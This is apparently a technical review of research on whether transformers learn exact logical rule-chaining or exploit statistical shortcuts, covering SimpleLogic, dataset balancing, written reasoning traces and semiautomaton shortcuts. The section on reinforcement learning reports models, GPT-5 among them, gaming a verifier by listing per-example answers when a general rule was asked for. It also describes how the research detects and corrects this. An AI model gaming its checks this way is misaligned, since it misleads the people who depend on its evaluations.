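The RP-trained model scored 7.2 points lower when the number of rules no longer helped predict the answer. The model trained on RP_b, which removes this one statistical feature, did better than the RP-trained model on all three test sets, including RP itself, where counting rules could still have helped.

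### How much does the rule count explain?

The RP-trained model's use of the number of rules seems to explain only part of its drop from RP to RP_b, although Zhang and colleagues write that the drop "can only be explained" this way. The model trained on RP_b also did worse on RP_b than on RP, by 2.6 points in the original and 2.8 in the replication, even though counting rules would have helped it little in training. RP_b therefore seems to be somewhat harder in itself. Subtracting this second model's drop from the RP-trained model's leaves 4.6 points in the original and 4.0 in the replication.

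RP_b is probably harder because selecting problems by their answers also changes their other features. Among 80-rule problems, the selection raises the share of false queries from 7% to 50%. A query that can't be proved even with 80 rules is unusual, and its problem probably has few facts, long rules, or few rules that conclude the query. Such problems are much more common in RP_b, so the number of facts, the branching factor and other features shift along with the answers. Even the remaining 4 or 5 points could be partly due to the model relying on one of these other features. The large false problems may also require an especially long search, which would make them difficult for a model that chains rules imperfectly.

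A more direct test would take a false query and keep adding rules that leave it unprovable, so that the number of rules changes but the correct answer stays the same. A model that chains rules would keep answering "false", while a model that relies on the number of rules would answer "true" more often as rules were added.

The improvement on LP is better evidence that the rule count matters, because the LP test set was the same for both models. But it also shows that the rule count is only part of the problem. Training on RP_b instead of RP removed about a quarter of the depth-6 errors on LP in the original experiment and about a seventh in the replication. Even the better model got 31.9% of these problems wrong.

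The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the original and replicated RP-trained models scored 7.3 points apart on LP at depth 6, which is as large as the whole gain in the replication. The evidence that scores improved is stronger, since both teams also found gains on LP at every depth from 2 to 5.

### What balancing costs

The cost of this method depends on how lopsided the answers are. Suppose an experimenter wants N problems with a certain feature value, such as 80 rules, and a share p of these problems have the more common answer. A random sample of N contains only (1 − p)N problems with the rarer answer. Keeping all of them and an equal number of the others gives 2(1 − p)N problems. To end up with N, the experimenter has to start with a sample k times as large, where

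```
k = N / (2(1 − p)N) = 0.5 / (1 − p)
```

For the 80-rule problems, p is 0.927 and k is about 6.8. The most lopsided value determines how much data and computing the whole dataset needs. Zhang and colleagues estimated that evening out the answers for problems with up to 110 rules would take more than 100 times the data, or 200 hours of computing. The formula then implies that more than 99.5% of the answers in the most lopsided group are the same.

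Combining features makes the answers more lopsided still. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three features, and the formula reproduces their figures apart from a small rounding difference:

| Problems with | True answers | k by the formula | k as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| The same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 | 55.6 |

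A factor of 55.6 is manageable, since the same processor would need less than five days at the speed that Zhang and colleagues report. But this factor is for a single combination of values, and other combinations can be more lopsided. With up to 30 facts and 120 rules, these two counts alone have as many as 3,600 combinations, so a dataset of 560,000 problems averages about 156 problems per combination. Dividing the branching factor into ten ranges would reduce this to about 16, and with 99.1% of answers true, most groups of 16 would contain no false answers.

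As p approaches 1, k grows without bound. A description with enough features fits only one problem, which has only one answer, so no problem with the opposite answer is available to balance it. Removing every property that predicts the answer is therefore impossible. It would also be undesirable, because the existence of a proof is one of those properties.

### Cheaper ways to balance

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing several statistical features together is computationally infeasible. Their argument is convincing for their method, which generates random problems and discards most of them, but it does not rule out constructing balanced problems directly.

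*RobustLR* (2022), a benchmark for testing how models respond to small logical changes, uses a modified version of the LP sampler. Each set of premises comes with similar numbers of statements for the different answers. If the same premises appear equally often with true and false queries, no property of the premises alone can predict the answer, including the number of rules, the number of facts, the branching factor and any property nobody has considered. In SimpleLogic, an experimenter could do the same by choosing one provable and one unprovable atom from each problem as queries. Selecting problems by depth afterwards could upset the balance, unless both queries were kept or dropped together.

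Balancing within each set of premises cannot remove features that involve the query, such as the number of rules that conclude it. Vompa and Tammet tried to weaken these features too by creating, for each training problem, a nearly identical one with the opposite answer. To make an unprovable query provable, their program adds a rule that completes a proof and deletes another rule with the same conclusion. To make a provable query in RP unprovable, it removes rules or facts until no proof is left, and it usually replaces each with one that leaves the query unprovable.

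In the combined RP data, the correlation between the number of rules and the answer fell from 0.28 to 0.02. For the number of rules whose conclusion is the query, it fell from 0.49 to 0.13. These values are low partly because the original problems and their twins have correlations of opposite sign, which cancel when the two groups are combined. Vompa and Tammet note that a model that learned to distinguish twins from originals could still use the statistics of each group.

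The effect of adding twins to the training data depended on whether Vompa and Tammet's RP-trained models learned only to give answers or also to write out derivations. Among models that learned both, adding twins raised average accuracy on LP from 76.9% to 85.1%, with the total amount of training data held constant. Each average comes from three training runs, and accuracy varied considerably among the runs without twins.

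The twins often sharply reduced accuracy in models that learned only to give answers. In the simplest version, accuracy on RP fell from 87.9% to 55.7%, and in three of the four versions it ended up close to chance. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that depends entirely on statistical features has nothing to learn from once they are gone. This would mean that much of the original 87.9% came from such features. The features may instead help early in training, by giving the model something easy to improve on before it learns anything harder. The final accuracy scores are compatible with both explanations.

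### Evidence from other models and datasets

Another way to detect statistical features is to test a model not trained on logic problems. Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023) did this with a large version of RoBERTa in *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*. They left the network unchanged and trained only a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the network's internal numbers. On SimpleLogic, the probe was right 61.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for always giving the same answer. On the 2020 dataset of Clark and colleagues, it did no better than chance.

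RoBERTa had learned only to fill in missing words in ordinary text, so it very probably wasn't chaining rules. The additional 11 points more plausibly come from surface properties of the text. Length is an obvious candidate, because longer SimpleLogic problems generally have more rules.

Pirozelli and colleagues also trained the whole network on one dataset and then fitted a new probe for another. The network trained on Clark and colleagues' data reached 99.4% on those data but only 62.9% on SimpleLogic, hardly more than the untrained network. The network trained on SimpleLogic reached 92.4% on SimpleLogic and 51.0% on Clark and colleagues' data. Pirozelli and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that the networks had mostly learned statistical features of each dataset. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one between RP and LP. The datasets use different sentence patterns,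 and the probe receives the numbers of only one token, so the format alone could prevent a network from transferring.

Pirozelli and colleagues fitted probes to each layer and found that SimpleLogic was the only one of four datasets on which accuracy began to rise in the early layers. Earlier research had found that these layers mainly represent surface information such as sentence length. Pirozelli and colleagues suggest that the network may use a simple heuristic such as the number of premises, but they did not test this by varying that number.

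Statistical features also occur outside SimpleLogic. Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022) tested transformers on several restricted forms of English with different logical structures. The models did surprisingly well, but closer analysis suggested that they had fitted superficial patterns instead of learning the logical principles.

Models differ in how much they benefit from such patterns. *JustLogic* (2025) tests models on automatically generated deductive problems, and a simple rule based on overlapping words can guess many of the answers. The paper also rescored each model on problems where this rule does not help. On these problems, the lead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 over Meta's older Llama3-70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points. The pattern had raised the weaker models' scores substantially but the strongest model's score very little.

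## Do more data, proofs or written steps remove the shortcuts?

Balancing the number of rules removed only some of the errors on unfamiliar problems. Researchers have also considered larger samples, trained models on proofs, and let them write out their steps before answering. How well these remedies work depends largely on how much the model must still do in a single pass.

### Right on average or right on every input

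A model can reach a small average error with relatively few examples. For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Exact learning, which requires the right answer on every possible input, is much harder, and György and colleagues prove that learning exactly from random examples can be impractically slow.

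Their theorem is about a learner that must work out which of several candidate rules produced the labels in its training data. Take the two candidates that are hardest to tell apart, and let p be the probability that they disagree on a random example. With fewer than 1/(2p) examples, any learner has at least a 1/4 chance of failing to identify the rule, for at least one of the candidates. The proof is short:

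1. The chance that n random examples all fall where the two rules agree is (1 − p)^n, which is at least 1 − np. If n is at most 1/(2p), this is at least 1/2.
2. When that happens, both rules give the same training data, so the learner cannot tell them apart and must be wrong about one of them.
3. The two failure probabilities therefore add up to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4.

For example, 100 random bits can be read as two 50-bit numbers. One rule answers "true" if the first number is greater than the second, and the other if it is greater or equal. They disagree only when the numbers are equal, which has probability 2^−50. The theorem then requires at least 2^49 examples (about 5.6 × 10^14). The number is this large even though both rules are linear classifiers, true and false answers are almost equally common, and every input is equally likely. A learner that chose the wrong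 rule would make one mistake in about 10^15 inputs, so no ordinary test would detect the error.

György and colleagues show that learners with certain symmetries cannot avoid the failure described by the theorem by happening to favour the right rule, though other learners could. Swapping the two numbers and reversing every label turns data for "greater or equal" into data for "greater". A learner that treats both labels alike, and all input positions alike, therefore has the same chance of failing on either rule. This result covers simple feed-forward networks, and György and colleagues state that a similar one applies to transformers.

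However, the theorem doesn't explain why BERT failed on SimpleLogic. The RP-trained BERT gave wrong answers to about 1.4% of RP problems, so the minimum number of examples needed to distinguish its procedure from forward chaining is only about 36, and its training set contained hundreds of thousands. The theorem matters more for rare errors. If a procedure fails on one RP problem in a million, a training set of 500,000 RP problems could easily contain none that it gets wrong, yet such problems might be common in LP.

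Well-chosen examples can be far more efficient than random ones. György and colleagues prove that for any linear rule on a finite set of inputs, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples is enough for a maximum-margin classifier to learn the rule, where d is the number of values in each input. This classifier leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes. For 100 bits, it needs at most 202 examples instead of 5.6 × 10^14. But the examples must suit both the rule and the learner, and they expect that a neural network trained on the same 202 would do very badly.

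### Training can undo an exact solution

György and colleagues also discuss a result from Van den Broeck's talk. If someone sets a transformer's weights so that it solves a logic problem exactly, further training on examples of that problem can destroy the solution, even though there are no mistakes to correct.

György and colleagues blame the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on how much probability the model gives to the right answer. It falls as the model becomes more confident, so training keeps changing the weights even after every answer is correct. For a linear classifier, these changes lead towards the maximum-margin classifier for the training examples, which may not be the exact rule. When György and colleagues simulated this for the "greater than" rule, the number of examples needed for an exact result grew exponentially with the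 length of the numbers.

A loss that only counted wrong answers would not change an exact solution, but it is known to be hard to train with. The linear case is only an analogy for transformers, but it suggests that training might not keep a solution like the hand-built BERT even if it reached one.

### Writing the whole proof first

A true-or-false label contains little information about how to reach the answer, so Enström and colleagues added proofs to the training data. They used BART, a pretrained transformer that can generate text and is similar in size to BERT. One model, WP-BART (for "whole proof"), writes a complete proof followed by the answer. The other, SIP-BART, writes one step at a time with the help of a conventional program. The table gives percent accuracy over all depths, with their retrained BERT for comparison.

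| Training data | Test data | BERT | WP-BART | SIP-BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | LP | 98.6 | 93.9 | 99.98 |
| LP | RP | 75.0 | 80.6 | 99.87 |
| LP | RP_b | 72.7 | 81.4 | 99.81 |
| RP | LP | 84.7 | 75.2 | 99.99 |
| RP | RP | 98.5 | 84.5 | 99.99 |
| RP | RP_b | 96.4 | 85.5 | 100 |
| RP_b | LP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 99.99 |
| RP_b | RP | 98.8 | 88.7 | 99.98 |
| RP_b | RP_b | 97.9 | 89.9 | 99.99 |

WP-BART did better than BERT in only two of the nine cases. Enström and colleagues conclude that the model still uses shortcuts. The version trained on LP lost 13 points when it was tested on problems from RP, which supports their conclusion.

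The evidence that the RP-trained WP-BART counts rules is weaker. Enström and colleagues point out that training on RP_b gave better results than training on RP. But the RP-trained WP-BART scored slightly higher on RP_b, where the number of rules is much less informative, than on RP. BERT lost 2.1 points in the same comparison. WP-BART also answered only 84.3% of RP problems correctly at depth 0, where no rule is needed. Many of its errors must therefore have a cause other than long chains, and relying on the number of rules would not obviously explain them.

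### One rule at a time

SIP-BART divides the work between a network and a program:

1. The network reads the facts, rules and query. It writes either a rule to apply next or a final "true" or "false".
2. The program checks that the facts include all the rule's conditions. If they do, it adds the conclusion to the facts and writes out the updated problem.
3. The network reads the updated problem as if it were new.

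If the rule does not apply, the program leaves the problem unchanged and the network tries again, for up to 100 rounds. For training, Enström and colleagues split the proofs into nearly four million separate steps.

SIP-BART answered more than 99.8% of problems correctly in all nine cases, and every step was also correct in at least 99.1% of problems. Most of the remaining errors were rules that were not in the problem, typically copies of a real rule with a condition missing.

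These results show that the network can reliably take a single step, but not that it can chain rules internally. In the earlier example about Bob, the network picks the rule "big people are rough", and the program adds "Bob is rough" to the facts. Proving that Bob is green then takes only one step. The network never has to derive an intermediate conclusion and use it in the same pass, because the program stores each conclusion and runs the network again. Even a final "false" only requires comparing each rule with the current facts.

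Enström and colleagues think that training on single steps makes the network less likely to learn the misleading correlations. These correlations would also help it little, since the number of rules doesn't indicate which rule to apply next.

### Written forward chaining

A model can also keep track of the proved atoms in its own output. György and colleagues trained a ten-layer transformer from scratch on RP problems, once to answer immediately and once to write a forward-chaining trace first. For the facts A and B, the rules "if A then C" and "if B and C then D", and the query D, such a trace looks roughly like this:

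```
Facts: A, B.        If A then C.        New fact: C.
Facts: A, B, C.     If B and C then D.  New fact: D.
Facts: A, B, C, D.  Answer: yes.
```

The problems had 5 to 20 atoms, at most 40 rules and depths up to 6. A generator supplied new problems throughout training in place of a fixed dataset. On randomly generated test problems, the model that wrote traces scored 100% on RP and 99.9% on LP, which it had not seen in training. The model that answered immediately did much worse on both.

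György and colleagues stress that even this is not exact learning. A perfect score on their 2,048 test problems would not have proved exactness either, because a model that fails on one problem in 2,000 has more than a one-in-three chance of passing them all.

WP-BART also writes out its reasoning, yet its RP-trained version scored only 75.2% on LP. The results probably differ partly because the other experiment's trace repeats the full list of facts after every step. Each next step then depends only on the rules and the latest list, as in SIP-BART, except that the model's own text replaces the program. But the two experiments also differ in problem size, amount of data and model, and WP-BART started from a pretrained network and learned from backward-chaining proofs. Without an experiment that varies these differences one at a time, we can't tell which matters most.

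### Symbols never seen in training

*To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write traces by changing the names of the atoms instead of the sampler, which should make no difference to the logic. The team trained ten-layer transformers to write similar traces for RP-style problems. The atoms came from a set of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 symbols, each a single token. Some of the tests used atoms from another 100 tokens that never appeared in training. The team did not test on LP.

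All the models did well on familiar symbols, but the standard transformer failed even when only the query symbol was unfamiliar. It either left that symbol out of its trace or wrote a familiar one in its place.

The failure has two causes. One is that the model had learned never to write those tokens, because they were never part of a correct output. The other is that the lists of numbers representing the unseen tokens had become nearly identical, so the model could hardly distinguish them. Lazić and colleagues prove that, under a simplified training method, each step changes the distance between two unseen tokens as follows:

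```
new distance ≤ (1 − ηλ + ηr²p) × old distance
```

Here η is the step size and λ is the strength of weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. The constant r limits the size of the model's final internal numbers, and p is the highest probability the model gives to either token. As the model learns that these tokens never occur, p approaches 0, the factor drops below 1 and the distance shrinks.

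The team tried several remedies. One was "copy attention", an extra path that lets the model copy a token's representation directly from the input to the output. With copy attention and training on 9,600 symbols, the model could handle an unfamiliar query, but not an input made up entirely of unfamiliar symbols. Keeping the token representations fixed at their random starting values let every model handle unseen symbols. Resetting them every 100 training steps also worked if the model had copy attention or had trained on enough different symbols.

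Completely untrained tokens are rare in normal use because most systems split an unknown word into familiar pieces, but some released models contain them. Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, have 99 unused tokens. When Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest version on logic problems, it reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 training steps with letters or adjectives as atoms, but took about 5,000 with unused tokens. High accuracy on a different sampler therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has learned a procedure that works for any names.

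### Better direct answers through written steps

Learning to write derivations can also improve the answers a model gives without writing out steps. Vompa and Tammet trained models on RP to produce both a direct answer and a derivation for each problem. They blocked attention between the two outputs, so the direct answer could not use the written steps and any benefit had to come from parameters that both tasks shared.

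In the eight-layer models, this joint training raised direct accuracy on LP by an average of 18.9 points. Letting every token in the problem use information from all the others, instead of only earlier ones, added 8.4 points. The near-identical twins described earlier helped only when combined with joint training.

Even with all three changes, an eight-layer model answered only about 62% of depth-6 LP problems correctly, compared with 95% on RP. Vompa and Tammet then increased the number of layers in stages up to 128. The largest models did about as well on LP problems without written steps as with them, up to the depth they had trained on, but written steps still gave better results on longer chains.

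This is the best evidence so far that training can remove most of the gap between RP and LP without written steps at test time. The result required a combination of measures and many more layers than the hand-built BERT needs for chains of the same length.

### Rules that the training data leave out

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) tested the sceptical claim that neural networks only ever interpolate, meaning that they predict a new case from similar training cases. The test used a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every time step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Gray never told the model the correct result for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns.

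Copying the result of a similar pattern gives the wrong answer here, because changing any one cell reverses the result. But a wrong prediction for the missing pattern also causes errors in later predictions, and the model does receive feedback on those. Small two-layer transformers sometimes used this feedback to work out the missing result. With the standard amount of training, 8 of 80 runs succeeded. With longer training on patterns that had initially failed, 47 of 60 did. On a more complex rule with more visible patterns, all ten runs succeeded, but none did when the model predicted only one time step.

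Gray's second test is closer to rule-chaining. A model had to identify two arithmetic or logical operations from an example, then apply them in order to a new number. Gray left one of the 49 possible pairs of operations out of training. The model did better on pairs left out this way than similarity-based methods did. When Gray removed the intermediate results from the training outputs, accuracy fell by roughly half.

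These results show that transformers can sometimes go beyond interpolation, although success often depends on the random starting point. Gray's models learned fixed rules during training, so the results do not show that a model can apply new rules stated in a text.

### Building exact chaining into the network

Another approach is to change the architecture so that it favours an exact procedure. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) describes a layer that stores information about every pair of items. To decide whether one person is another's ancestor, the layer looks for a third person who connects them. It repeats this search, and each round can join connections found in earlier rounds. Ordinary attention takes a weighted average over all candidates, which becomes less precise as their number grows. This layer instead counts the candidates that pass a yes-or-no test and outputs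 only comparisons between such counts.

Mohsenvand paired this layer with a 7-billion-parameter language model, which read the individual sentences and did not change during training. The layer learned from yes-or-no answers about families described in at most 16 statements. In all six training runs, it then answered every ancestor question correctly in texts of 1,000 statements. The language model alone scored 44%.

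The tests inside the layer have finitely many possible outcomes, so a program can check them all. These checks proved that all 23 layers that had learned the task were correct for texts of any length, which no number of test problems could prove. The proof assumes that the family relations contain no cycles and that the language model reads each sentence correctly.

The result also fits the theorem of György and colleagues. If a layer can represent only a limited set of procedures, that set is less likely to include two that differ only on extremely rare inputs, which may be why short texts were enough. But this limit makes the layer less general. The ancestor rule is the same in every text, while SimpleLogic gives new rules with every problem. The layer's computation also grows with the cube of the number of items. The combined system is still weak at reading. On CLUTRR, a set of family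 stories written by people, it answered 64.6% correctly from the text, compared with 33.3% for the language model alone and 73.2% for the best frontier model that writes out its reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning and its own shortcuts

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many models to write long reasoning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program called a verifier checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Any procedure that passes the check earns the reward, whether or not it is sound. On a true-or-false question, a random guess passes half the time.

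*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Jiang and Zhai (2026), compares reinforcement learning with ordinary training on correct answers. Each problem gives comparisons between neighbours in a row of people, in shuffled order, and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. They trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on other relations such as seniority, then tested it on "in front of" and "behind". Ordinary training gave perfect scores on the relations it covered but raised accuracy on the new wording only from 55.6% to 56.4%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 81.2%, although the two methods used different data and amounts of training. In rows of 256 or more people, the model trained with reinforcement learning still gave inconsistent answers when the same facts were worded differently.

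Reinforcement learning can also introduce new shortcuts. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies problems in which a model must infer a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The verifier checked only whether the output gave the right direction for each train in the examples. Models trained with reinforcement learning, including GPT-5, often listed the direction of every train instead of stating a rule. Older models without such training, including GPT-4o, did not.

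To detect these lists, the paper applies the same output to a logically equivalent version of the problem, such as one with different names, where a general rule still works but a list of individual trains fails. This resembles testing an RP-trained model on LP, since both tests change something that shouldn't matter. But the task is induction, so the result doesn't show that the same models take shortcuts when they apply given rules.

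A better verifier is one possible solution. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) works out mathematically when training can raise the reward while making answers less correct. It proposes carefully checking a sample of responses and using the results to correct the training. This method worked in simple simulated decision problems.

Others try to remove the cues from the problems. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on synthetic logic problems, each with new random strings as names. It makes problems unprovable by corrupting one randomly chosen premise in a proof tree, so models can't use the position of the change as a cue. These measures block many simple cues, but not necessarily all.

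### Current models with and without written reasoning

In 2025, György and colleagues wrote that frontier AI systems "regularly and consistently falter on easily-solvable deductive reasoning tasks". Whether they still do depends heavily on whether they are allowed to write out steps before answering.

Jiang and Zhai had eight general-purpose models answer queries about definite clauses without writing out any reasoning. The atoms were invented words, and half the queries were provable. Each unprovable query was the conclusion of a rule, but its derivation was broken at one point. The table shows percent accuracy for three of the models, averaged over two ways of wording the rules.

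| Number of rules | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97 | 78 | 59 | 54 | 49 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94 | 68 | 56 | 52 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 66 | 60 | 53 | 52 | 46 |

With 32 or more rules, these models did little better than guessing. Proofs also became longer as the number of rules grew, so the results do not isolate the effect of depth. But they show that large general models can fail in a single pass on the type of problem that a much smaller BERT learned to answer well on its own training distribution.

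Results are very different with written reasoning. Jiang and Zhai gave GPT-5.4 the problems about rows of people at four levels of reasoning effort. The equivalent wording replaces some statements like "Amy is in front of Bob" with "Bob is behind Amy".

| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 people, original wording | 4 to 1,024 people, equivalent wording | 2,048 people, original wording | 2,048 people, equivalent wording |
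|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

At high effort, GPT-5.4, which is no longer among the newest models, made almost no mistakes with up to 1,024 people. The general claim from 2025 is therefore too broad for models that write out their reasoning. But GPT-5.4 still doesn't meet György and colleagues' stricter standard, because its accuracy on the equivalent wording fell to 65.0% with 2,048 people. The longer problems also mixed the two wordings in a different pattern, so length alone may not explain the drop.

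These problems allow an exact shortcut, as Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. Each person at an end of the row appears in only one statement, and that statement is enough to answer the question. If Amy is at one end and the statement about her is "Amy is in front of Bob", she must be in front of everyone. The high scores therefore don't prove that GPT-5.4 chained hundreds of comparisons, and its errors on the longest rows may come from difficulty finding or interpreting a single sentence. Testing the definite-clause problems with written reasoning would be more informative, but Jiang and Zhai ran those only in a single pass.

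Written reasoning also helps less when the premises contradict each other. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on synthetic chains of logic and found that models had the most trouble with contradictions. Models not trained specifically for reasoning tended to follow the chain and ignore the contradiction. Reasoning-trained models noticed it more often but still unreliably, and their success depended on whether the contradiction came before or after the chain. SimpleLogic can't test for this weakness, because definite clauses never contradict each other. A model that applied rules perfectly but stopped when it reached the query would still miss a contradiction elsewhere in the text.

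## How can a few layers do the work of many steps?

A model that answers in a single pass has a fixed number of layers, but it can sometimes get the result of a much longer procedure by doing most of the steps in parallel. Liu and colleagues worked out when this is possible for machines with finitely many states, then trained transformers to see whether they learn such solutions. The theory applies only partly to rule-chaining, because each of these machines follows a fixed table of state changes, while SimpleLogic gives new rules with every problem.

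### Semiautomata

A semiautomaton has a finite set of states, a finite set of input symbols and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol:

```
next state = δ(current state, symbol)
```

Parity needs two states, "odd" and "even", and the symbol 1 switches between them. A game with three cups in a row and a ball under one of them needs three states, one for each position of the ball. The symbol A swaps the left and middle cups, and B swaps the middle and right cups.

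The task is to read a string of T symbols and output the state after each one. The obvious method is to follow the table step by step, which a transformer with T layers can do by using one layer per step. But each new state is then one layer deeper than the last. As *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains, shallower layers can't access that state, so the model eventually runs out of layers.

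Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the input length T. The definition applies to a family of networks, one for each length. They also want the width, meaning how many numbers a network handles in parallel, to stay moderate. Otherwise, a very wide network with a few layers could memorise the answer to every possible string.

### Composing steps in pairs

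Shortcuts of this kind exist for every semiautomaton. They work by treating each symbol as a function that maps every state to its next state, instead of applying it to one known state. In the cup game, with the positions numbered 1 to 3, each symbol becomes a list of where the ball ends up from each position. A is [2 1 3], because it exchanges positions 1 and 2, and B is [1 3 2].

Applying A and then B takes 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2, so the pair is equivalent to the single function [3 1 2]. Nobody needs to know where the ball is to work this out. The grouping doesn't matter either, so a network can compose neighbouring pairs at the same time, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For eight symbols this takes three levels:

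```
symbols    A    B    A    B    B    A    A    A
level 1    [3 1 2]   [3 1 2]   [2 3 1]   [1 2 3]
level 2    [2 3 1]             [2 3 1]
level 3    [3 1 2]
```

In the last line, a ball starting on the left ends up on the right. Following the ball one swap at a time gives the same result, with positions 2, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Doubling the length of the string adds only one level, so 100 symbols need seven levels and a million need 20.

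In the transformer that Liu and colleagues construct, each level is one layer with two attention heads. One head reads the function stored at its own position. The other reads the function stored one position back in the first layer, two back in the second and four back in the third. The feed-forward part then composes the two functions. The function at position 8 therefore covers symbols 7 and 8 after one layer, 5 to 8 after two, and all eight after three.

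All positions do this simultaneously, so the third layer produces the states after steps 5, 6, 7 and 8 at once. Unlike a step-by-step procedure, the network does not use the state after step 5 to find the state after step 8. For a semiautomaton with |Q| states, the feed-forward part needs a width of |Q|² + |Q|, which is 12 for the cup game.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, criticise this construction because its weights depend on string length. A network built for 100 symbols would need different weights for 200. They prove the stronger result that one network with fixed weights can handle a string of any length T by running a block of eight layers about log₂ T times, followed by nine final layers.

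### Parity by counting

For parity, the single-layer count mentioned earlier is even shallower and works for any length. But attention that gives equal weight to all the symbols so far computes their average, not their sum. Each symbol has a weight of 1/10 after ten symbols but only 1/20 after 20, so the same average can correspond to different counts. To correct for this, Liu and colleagues add a dummy token at the start that absorbs some of the attention. With the right amount absorbed at each position, the result is always the count divided by 2T.

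The feed-forward part then turns the count into its remainder after division by two. A standard feed-forward part has no general operation for remainders, so the construction stores a separate entry for each possible count. The width of the feed-forward part grows with the length of the string, reaching about 800 for parity with 100 symbols. The entry for a count of 18 does not determine the entry for 35, so a trained network of this kind would have to learn each entry from examples.

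### When the number of layers can stay fixed

Counting with remainders is one of only two building blocks that a large class of semiautomata needs. The other is a memory unit, which holds a value until a new one replaces it. A single attention head can imitate a memory unit by attending to the most recent symbol that wrote a value.

A toy train on a circular track with four stations illustrates how such parts fit together. The symbol "advance" moves the train one station in its current direction, and "reverse" turns it around. The direction depends only on whether the number of reversals so far is odd or even, so one layer can compute it for every step at once. Each "advance" then counts as +1 or −1, and the station is the remainder when the sum of these numbers is divided by four. Two counts, the second using the result of the first, are therefore enough to find the train's station after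 any number of steps.

A 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes shows that every finite semiautomaton decomposes into a cascade of simple parts. If counters and memory units are the only parts needed, the semiautomaton is solvable. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any solvable semiautomaton with a number of layers that does not depend on the input length T. That number can still be large, since the bound grows slightly faster than the square of the number of states. The width can grow exponentially with the number of states. For strings of moderate length, composing steps in pairs may well need fewer layers.

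Some solvable machines have much better solutions than the theorem guarantees. One example is a walker on a row of squares with a wall at each end, where a step into a wall has no effect. Adding up the moves can give the wrong position, because the sum includes blocked moves. With squares numbered 0 to 3, a walker who starts at 0, tries to move right five times and then moves left once ends up at 2, although the sum is 4. A transformer can find the right position with two layers. The first keeps running totals of the moves. The second uses them to find when the walker was last at a wall, where its position is known, and counts only the moves since then. This "gridworld" solution works for rows of any length, though it needs either a slightly non-standard operation or a very wide feed-forward part.

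Tracking the order of objects under arbitrary rearrangements is a solvable problem with four objects but not with five. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer of fixed depth and moderate width can track five objects over arbitrarily long strings, unless the problem classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve by counting inputs and comparing the count with a threshold. NC¹ allows only simpler gates, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Researchers generally assume that NC¹ is larger. If so, composing the rearrangements in pairs, which takes logarithmic depth, is essentially the best method for five objects.

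### What training finds

As with the hand-built BERT, training may not find the solutions that these proofs construct. Liu and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2-style transformers on 19 semiautomata, using strings of 100 random symbols. They varied the number of layers from 1 to 16 and repeated each training run 20 times. The models saw at most a few million of the more than 10³⁰ possible strings, so they could not have memorised the answers.

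The table gives the percentage of individual states that the models predicted correctly. The first number in each cell is the best of the 20 runs, and the second is the median.

| Task | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker on nine squares | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Parity | 99.8 / 83.0 | 100 / 80.9 | 99.7 / 84.9 | 100 / 86.4 | 100 / 99.3 |
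| Train with four stations | 98.0 / 63.6 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Order of four objects | 17.6 / 15.1 | 27.1 / 22.9 | 72.5 / 43.6 | 98.7 / 88.1 | 99.9 / 97.8 |
| Order of five objects, even rearrangements only | 23.1 / 18.7 | 46.7 / 30.5 | 100 / 99.4 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Order of five objects | 11.8 / 11.0 | 19.7 / 16.5 | 51.8 / 37.6 | 97.2 / 91.3 | 99.9 / 99.1 |

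With enough layers, the best run exceeded 99% accuracy on all 19 semiautomata. A 16-layer model has too few layers to follow 100 steps one after another, so the successful models must have learned some kind of shortcut.

Training did not reliably produce a shortcut. Half of the 12-layer parity models scored 86.4% or less, although a single layer is enough in theory. Accuracy rose and fell during training, and some models got worse the longer they trained.

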